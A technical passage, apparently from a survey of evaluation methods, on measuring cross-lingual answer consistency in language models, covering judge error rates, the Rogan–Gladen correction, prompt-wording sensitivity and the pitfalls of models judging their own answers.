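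- Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *SwissGov-RSD*, had people mark differences in meaning in 224 government documents, in English paired with German, French or Italian. Language models and encoders found these differences much less well than those in one-language, sentence-level or artificial tests. The documents are much longer than typical answers, which may explain part of the drop.
- *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) pairs idioms across languages. An LLM labelled sample pairs as equivalent, partly equivalent or different. On average, 68.5% of the pairs passed under a strict standard and 92.3% under a lenient one. People who rated 200 Chinese–English pairs were slightly stricter than the LLM.

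The ties in Yin's study come close to a test of sameness, but a judge can rate two answers as equally good even when they differ in meaning. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of studies that use such judges, includes work that applied a judge to several languages without having humans check even its verdicts on quality.

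For now, measuring how well a judge matches German and English answers probably requires bilingual readers to label some pairs. The sample should include near misses, such as "halb acht" (7:30) and "half eight" (8:30), because even a poor judge can tell obviously different answers apart.

### Questions whose right answer depends on language or place

Even a perfect judge can produce a misleading score if the right answer changes with the language. The answer to "What number do I call for an ambulance?" is 911 in the United States and 112 in Germany. The answer to "How old do I have to be to buy beer?" is 21 in the United States and 16 in Germany. A model that assumes a German-speaking user is in Germany may give different answers in English and German and be right both times.

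Suppose that the right answers to eight of a test's 100 questions depend on the user's country. A model that adapts all eight answers to the likely country can score at most 92%, whereas one that gives German users American answers can score 100%. The higher score would go to the model whose advice is less useful and, in an emergency, more dangerous.

The language of a question doesn't identify the country it is about. An English speaker who asks what number to call for an ambulance may need 911 in the United States, 999 in Britain or 000 in Australia, so the question has no single right answer even in English. The question should name the place, as in "What number should a person in Germany call for an ambulance?", so that the answer is 112 in every language. Laws change, so a question about a legal age should also give a date.

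Questions about words need a similar correction. The answer to "How many letters does the word 'Thursday' have?" is 8, but it becomes 10 if the translator replaces "Thursday" with "Donnerstag". The question should refer to "the English word 'Thursday'" and keep that word in every translation. Questions about measurements should specify the unit, because the same correct answer may be written with different numbers. Normal body temperature, for example, may be given as 98.6 in English and 37 in German.

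Screeners can find these questions before the test by checking whether each translation means the same thing as the original and whether the right answer is still the same. The emergency question passes the first check but fails the second. In *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (2025), four students did both checks on translated questions with the help of translation tools. For questions about laws or customs, people who live in the countries concerned would be more likely to notice a problem. Ohmer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing simple facts, such as birth years and atomic numbers, that don't change with the language.

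The tester should leave a question out of the consistency score if naming the place would defeat the question's purpose. For example, a question about whether to tip may be meant to show which country a model assumes. Such a question can go in a separate test that compares each answer with local practice.

Questions on which sources in different languages contradict each other should usually stay in the comparison. Ki and colleagues gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and changed a fact in the English one. The models' answers largely followed the article in the language of the question. A date or a name doesn't change with the reader's language, so these differing answers are a real inconsistency. The researchers argue that a model should point out the conflict.

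## Errors of the judge, and models that judge themselves

An LLM judge can mistakenly reject two answers that match, which lowers the consistency score, or accept two answers that differ, which raises it. If we know how often the judge makes each mistake, we can work out how far off the score is and often correct it.

### How the errors enter the score

Let $C$ be the true share of matching pairs. Let $s$ be the share of matching pairs that the judge recognises as the same, and $t$ the share of differing pairs that it recognises as different. The judge says "same" correctly for a share $sC$ of all pairs and wrongly for a share $(1-t)(1-C)$. The observed score is therefore

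$$O = sC + (1-t)(1-C)$$

Suppose a model's English answers match its German answers on 60% of questions, and match its Yoruba answers equally often. The judge correctly labels 95% of the matching pairs in both comparisons, but it mislabels more of the differing pairs as matching when the comparison is with Yoruba.

| Comparison | $C$ | $s$ | $t$ | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59 |
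| English and Yoruba | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65 |

With these invented numbers, the model appears six points more consistent in Yoruba than in German, entirely because of the judge. In actual tests, the judge Jev accepted more incorrect answers in Yoruba than in English.

We can also write the formula as a straight line:

$$O = (1-t) + (s+t-1)\,C$$

The judge's errors multiply real differences between models by the slope, $s+t-1$. With the Yoruba figures the slope is 0.75, so two models with true scores of 60% and 80% are scored at 65% and 80%, and the 20-point difference between them shrinks to 15 points. The 80% score is correct only because the judge's false matches and missed matches happen to cancel out at that level.

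A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the error in the score. If 90% of the verdicts on the 60% model are right, the score is 70% when all the mistakes are false matches and 50% when they are all missed matches.

Judge errors matter most when a model is very consistent. Suppose 98% of a model's answer pairs truly match, and the judge correctly labels 95% of matching pairs and 95% of non-matching pairs. It will report 6.8% disagreement, made up of 1.9% real disagreements and 4.9% matching pairs that it mislabeled. Nearly three quarters of the reported disagreements are therefore judge errors.

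### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for $C$ gives

$$C = \frac{O + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates how common a disease is from imperfect test results. For the Yoruba comparison, it gives $(0.65 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60$. For the German one, it gives $0.54/0.90 = 0.60$, so the false difference disappears.

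#### Estimating s and t

To estimate $s$ and $t$, the tester has people label a sample of pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the two. Suppose the Yoruba test has 1,000 pairs, and bilingual readers label 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | Judge says "same" | Judge says "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say "same" | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| People say "different" | 16 | 64 | 80 |

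This gives $s = 114/120 = 0.95$ and $t = 64/80 = 0.80$. Both are uncertain, especially $t$, which has a margin of error of about nine points because it comes from only 80 pairs. If the sample sizes are $m_s$ for matching pairs, $m_d$ for differing pairs and $n$ for the whole test, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{O(1-O)}{n} + \frac{C^2 s(1-s)}{m_s} + \frac{(1-C)^2\, t(1-t)}{m_d}\right]$$

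The correction removes the bias but makes the score less precise. Here the uncorrected 65% has a margin of error of three points, and the corrected 60% has a margin of seven.

The tester could do as well without the judge. People labelled 120 of the 200 pairs as matching, which already gives an estimate of 60% with the same seven-point margin. The correction wastes this information because it uses the sample only to measure $s$ and $t$.

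If the labelled pairs are a random sample of the test, it is better to ask how often people agree with each verdict. They found a match in 114 of the 130 pairs that the judge called the same (87.7%), and in 6 of the 70 that it called different (8.6%). Applying these rates to all 1,000 verdicts gives

$$C = 0.65 \times 0.877 + 0.35 \times 0.086 = 0.60$$

The margin of error is now about five points, the same as from labelling 380 pairs by hand. However, these rates apply only to this model and test. Of the pairs this judge calls the same, 98% would really match for a model with a true score of 90%, but only 67% for one with a true score of 30%. $s$ and $t$ don't depend on $C$ in this way, so they are more useful for scoring a second model with the same judge.

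A random sample also contains few differing pairs if the model is very consistent. With a true score of 97%, 200 labeled pairs would include only about six that differ, far too few to estimate $t$. The tester can label extra pairs that the judge called different, and then use the rates for each verdict, which remain valid when one verdict is sampled more heavily. Calculating $s$ and $t$ directly from this sample would give the wrong values.

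If a test compares many answers to each question, the sample should cover many questions. Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs, but a single odd answer appears in nine of them, so the judge's mistakes on those pairs will often have the same cause.

#### When the correction fails

The correction is reliable only to the extent that the labelled pairs resemble the pairs in the test. If a tester measured $t = 0.95$ on German answers and used it for Yoruba, the corrected score would be $(0.65 - 0.05)/0.90 = 67\%$, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 65%.

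The kind of disagreement matters as much as the language. Suppose a judge spots 98% of obvious differences but only 70% of near misses, such as "1759" and "1795". If half of the differing pairs in the labelled sample are near misses, $t$ is 0.84. If only a tenth of those in the real test are, $t$ is about 0.95. The tester should therefore measure $t$ separately for near misses and obvious differences, then weight each value by how common that kind is in the real test.

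Other failures are visible in the arithmetic:

- If $s + t = 1$, the judge says "same" equally often for matching and differing pairs. The correction then divides by zero, and no calculation can recover $C$.
- If $s + t$ is only slightly above 1, small errors become large ones. With $s = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$, a one-point change in the observed score moves the corrected score by ten points.
- If the observed score is higher than $s$ or lower than $1 - t$, the corrected score is impossible. An observed 97% with $s = t = 0.95$ becomes 102%. This can happen by chance, but it may also mean that the labelled pairs were harder than those in the test.

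The labels can be wrong too. When Bulian and colleagues had two people rate the same pair of short English answers, the raters disagreed 8% of the time. For longer answers in two languages, $s$ and $t$ may reflect the readers' standards as much as the judge's mistakes. Even with perfect labels, the correction applies only to the average, so it can't identify which verdicts are wrong.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

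The values of $s$ and $t$ depend on both the judge model and its prompt. Suppose a strict prompt gives $s = 0.85$ and $t = 0.98$, and a lenient one gives $s = 0.98$ and $t = 0.85$. A model with a true score of 60% would get 52% with the strict prompt and 65% with the lenient one.

A tester might expect such a difference between prompts that set different standards, but not between prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested reworded prompts with five judge models on 12 datasets. For each type of judgement, they took an existing prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings. They ran the judges at a temperature close to zero.

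| Condition | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Judges, same prompt five times | 0.89 |
| Ten people, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Judges, reworded prompts (average) | 0.40 |
| Judges, same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |

Rewording the prompt reduced agreement about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7. The 0.40 average comes from the study's results table, but its text gives 0.24. Both are far below the 0.80 for people, though that baseline isn't exact, since another measure of agreement on the same ratings gave 0.63.

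None of the tasks was a consistency test. The closest was rating from 1 to 5 how much content a text shares with a reference, where average kappa was 0.39, from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o. Each judge's ratings agreed more across prompts, with an average kappa of 0.69, when the task was to rate whether a given text supported an answer. The choice of judge model could matter more than the task. On correctness, kappa was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL.

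Differences in meaning may justify some of the variation. One original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and a rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful judge could answer yes to the original and no to the rewording. People who rated whether two prompts asked for the same evaluation gave an average of 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for such differences. But the people who worked from the reworded instructions faced the same shifts in meaning and agreed much more.

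Rewording the judge's prompt sometimes changed which model ranked first. When judges marked answers to SQuAD questions from four models, 43.3% of the models' rank positions changed between prompts, and Qwen3.6-Plus placed anywhere from first to fourth. In one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed. Each task had 100 examples, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the newest judges. The study includes a small comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but it measures whether the two models' judgments match, not whether GPT-5.1's judgments are consistent across prompts.

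Subasic and colleagues recommend running several prompts and keeping a verdict only if more than half of them produce it. On the shared-content task, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42 with the original prompt to 0.63. Part of the gain may come from dropping difficult cases, because 41% of the examples in the tasks with rating scales had no majority verdict. When the researchers kept those cases and used their average rating, the correlation on the shared-content task was still 0.61, but on a dialogue task it fell from 0.62 to 0.51.

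A yes/no question about sameness always produces a majority verdict if the number of prompts is odd. On the study's yes/no tasks, the original prompt gave the majority verdict 94.7% of the time, compared with 44% on the rating scales. But with only two possible verdicts, many of those matches would occur by chance, and kappa was no higher than for ratings. A tester can run three or five wordings of the judge's prompt on a few hundred pairs and report the range of scores. If that range is wider than the difference between two models' scores, the test can't show which model is more consistent.

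### The case for self-judging

In self-judging, a tester asks the model under test, rather than an outside judge, whether its own two answers mean the same. Ohmer and colleagues suggest this as an option for open-ended tasks, where consistency is hard to define. For their factual questions and benchmarks, they compute the reported scores from answer sets and label maps instead.

The case for self-judging rests on two premises:

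1. The test is about sameness by the model's own lights. If the model treats two answers as equivalent, they should count as consistent.
2. Comparing two answers is easier than producing them, so a model can judge sameness reliably even when its answers are unreliable.

#### Whose standard of sameness?

The first premise extends the reason for having the model write its own paraphrases and translations, but the model's judgement helps to make the test fair when it translates a question, whereas it decides the result when it compares the answers. A model might write "half past eight" in English and "halb acht" (7:30) in German, and then judge the two times to be the same. It would count as consistent by its own judgement, but an English speaker and a German speaker would arrive at the pharmacy an hour apart. Self-judging can at best measure whether the answers fit together according to the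 model, not whether its users get the same information.

The phrase "the model's own lights" also implies that the model has one standard of sameness. Consistency tests exist because a model's answers may change with the wording or language of the question, and its verdicts on sameness are answers too. If a model's verdict is "same" in English and "different" in German, the tester has no single verdict to use. The results on reworded prompts suggest that this could happen often. A tester who relies on the first premise should therefore ask the model the sameness question in several forms and check that the verdicts agree before using them to score anything else.

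#### Is comparing easier than answering?

The second premise is plausible for short factual answers. A model that sometimes gives Schiller's birth year as 1759 and sometimes as 1795 can still classify the two answers as different.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) had five models solve difficult mathematics and science problems. To estimate each answer's reliability, they cut off the model's written reasoning three quarters of the way through, had the model finish it again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. In three of the four benchmarks, the same answer could take several forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5", so the model under test judged whether two answers were equivalent. The researchers later re-scored four of the models with an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

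On the science problems, these four models were poor at judging their own answers without a reference solution. When they rated the probability that an answer was correct, they rated a right answer above a wrong one in only 49% to 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But when they compared an answer with the reference solution, they agreed with Claude's verdict on 83% to 91% of the answers. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the idea that a model can compare answers to problems it can't reliably solve.

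The premise is weaker when comparing two answers requires the same knowledge as producing them. To see that "halb acht" and "half past eight" are different times, a model has to know what "halb acht" means.

### Three objections to self-judging

#### A judge that always says "same"

A model that calls every pair the same has $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, so its observed score is $C + (1 - C) = 100\%$, however inconsistent its answers are. Since $s + t = 1$, the correction can't recover the true score. A less extreme bias is harder to notice. With $s = 0.98$ and $t = 0.50$, a model whose answers match on 60% of the questions would score 79%.

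A tester can check the judge by mixing in control pairs known to differ. A program can make these by taking two matching answers and changing a detail in one, such as "1759" to "1795" or "safe" to "not safe". The tester should also include pairs known to match, such as an answer and a checked translation of it, because a judge that labels every pair "different" would pass all the other controls.

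The number of controls limits how precisely they can measure $t$. Even if the model correctly rejects 60 out of 60 altered pairs, $t$ for pairs of that kind could be as low as about 95%. The controls also test only the differences that the tester thought of.

#### Models that favour their own text

A model may rate its own writing more favourably than other text. This would bias it towards its own answer when it compares answers from two models. In a consistency test, both answers come from the same model, but familiarity could still make the judge more lenient, for instance if both use its usual phrases and so look alike. In the formula, that would mean a higher $s$ and a lower $t$.

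GPT-3.5's answers were slightly more consistent when it used its own translations than when it used the benchmarks' versions. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model treats the senses it generates as slightly more equivalent in meaning. But this result is about how the model answered questions, not how it judged answers.

The re-scoring by Iwase and colleagues suggests the opposite. The two judges disagreed on fewer than 4% of the answers to the mathematics problems and on 9% to 17% of the answers to the science problems. On the science problems, using the outside judge, Claude, raised accuracy for three of the four models, by up to nine points. The researchers attribute this to Claude recognising more equivalent forms of the same answer. If so, the models erred mainly by judging too strictly, which lowers a consistency score. But the judges were comparing a model's answer with a reference,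 so the models could still be too lenient when comparing two of their own answers. Re-scoring also can't show which judge was right when the two disagreed.

The judges disagreed on 8.6% of the science answers from the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, but its accuracy changed by no more than a point because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

The prompt for two of the mathematics benchmarks may have caused some of the disagreements. It says to answer "NO" if one of the answers isn't numerical, but its examples include "x+1" and "1+x" as a "YES", so one judge could follow the rule and another the example.

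The study's main conclusion didn't depend on the judge. The researchers tested whether an answer that reappears is more likely to be correct, and whether reappearance predicts correctness better than other signals, such as the model's confidence. Under both judges, reappearance was the better predictor in the same nine of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in the other three. Self-judging may therefore be good enough for comparing methods on one set of answers. Judge errors affect a consistency score more, because people read it as a percentage that is meaningful on its own.

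Self-judging causes another problem when a test ranks several models, because each model is scored by a different judge. If two models are both 60% consistent but one is a more lenient judge, they could score 59% and 65%, as the German and Yoruba comparisons did. The simplest remedy is to use the same judge for every model, preferably one that isn't in the ranking.

#### One misunderstanding behind both answers and the verdict

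This objection is the most serious because ordinary checks can miss the problem. A model that misreads "halb acht" (7:30) as 8:30 will answer "8:30" in English and "halb acht" in German, and the same misreading will lead it to judge the two answers the same. The judge's mistakes therefore cluster on the pairs that the test is meant to catch.

Suppose a model's answers match on 60% of the questions, and a quarter of its disagreements come from misunderstandings like this one. As a judge, it misses all of those but spots 95% of the others, so $t$ is $0.75 \times 0.95 = 0.71$. With $s = 0.95$, its self-judged score is

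$$0.95 \times 0.60 + (1 - 0.7125) \times 0.40 = 0.685$$

Control pairs won't reveal the problem unless one of them involves the same misunderstanding. If the tester estimates $t$ as 0.95 from the controls, the "corrected" score is $(0.685 - 0.05)/0.90 = 71\%$, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 68.5%.

An outside judge helps if it doesn't share the misunderstanding. But many language models learn from similar text that contains some common mistakes, so two models can be wrong in the same way. Pairs of answers on which the model and the outside judge disagree are good candidates for a human check, but checking only those pairs would miss the errors that the model and the judge share.

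The best check is to have people label a random sample of the model's real answer pairs, including pairs that both judges called the same. Unlike the controls, this sample contains the model's own misunderstandings about as often as they occur. In the example, people would find that about 17% of the pairs the model called the same differ, far more than the 3% or so expected from the controls. The labelers have to know both languages well, because someone who also takes "halb acht" to mean 8:30 would label that pair the same.
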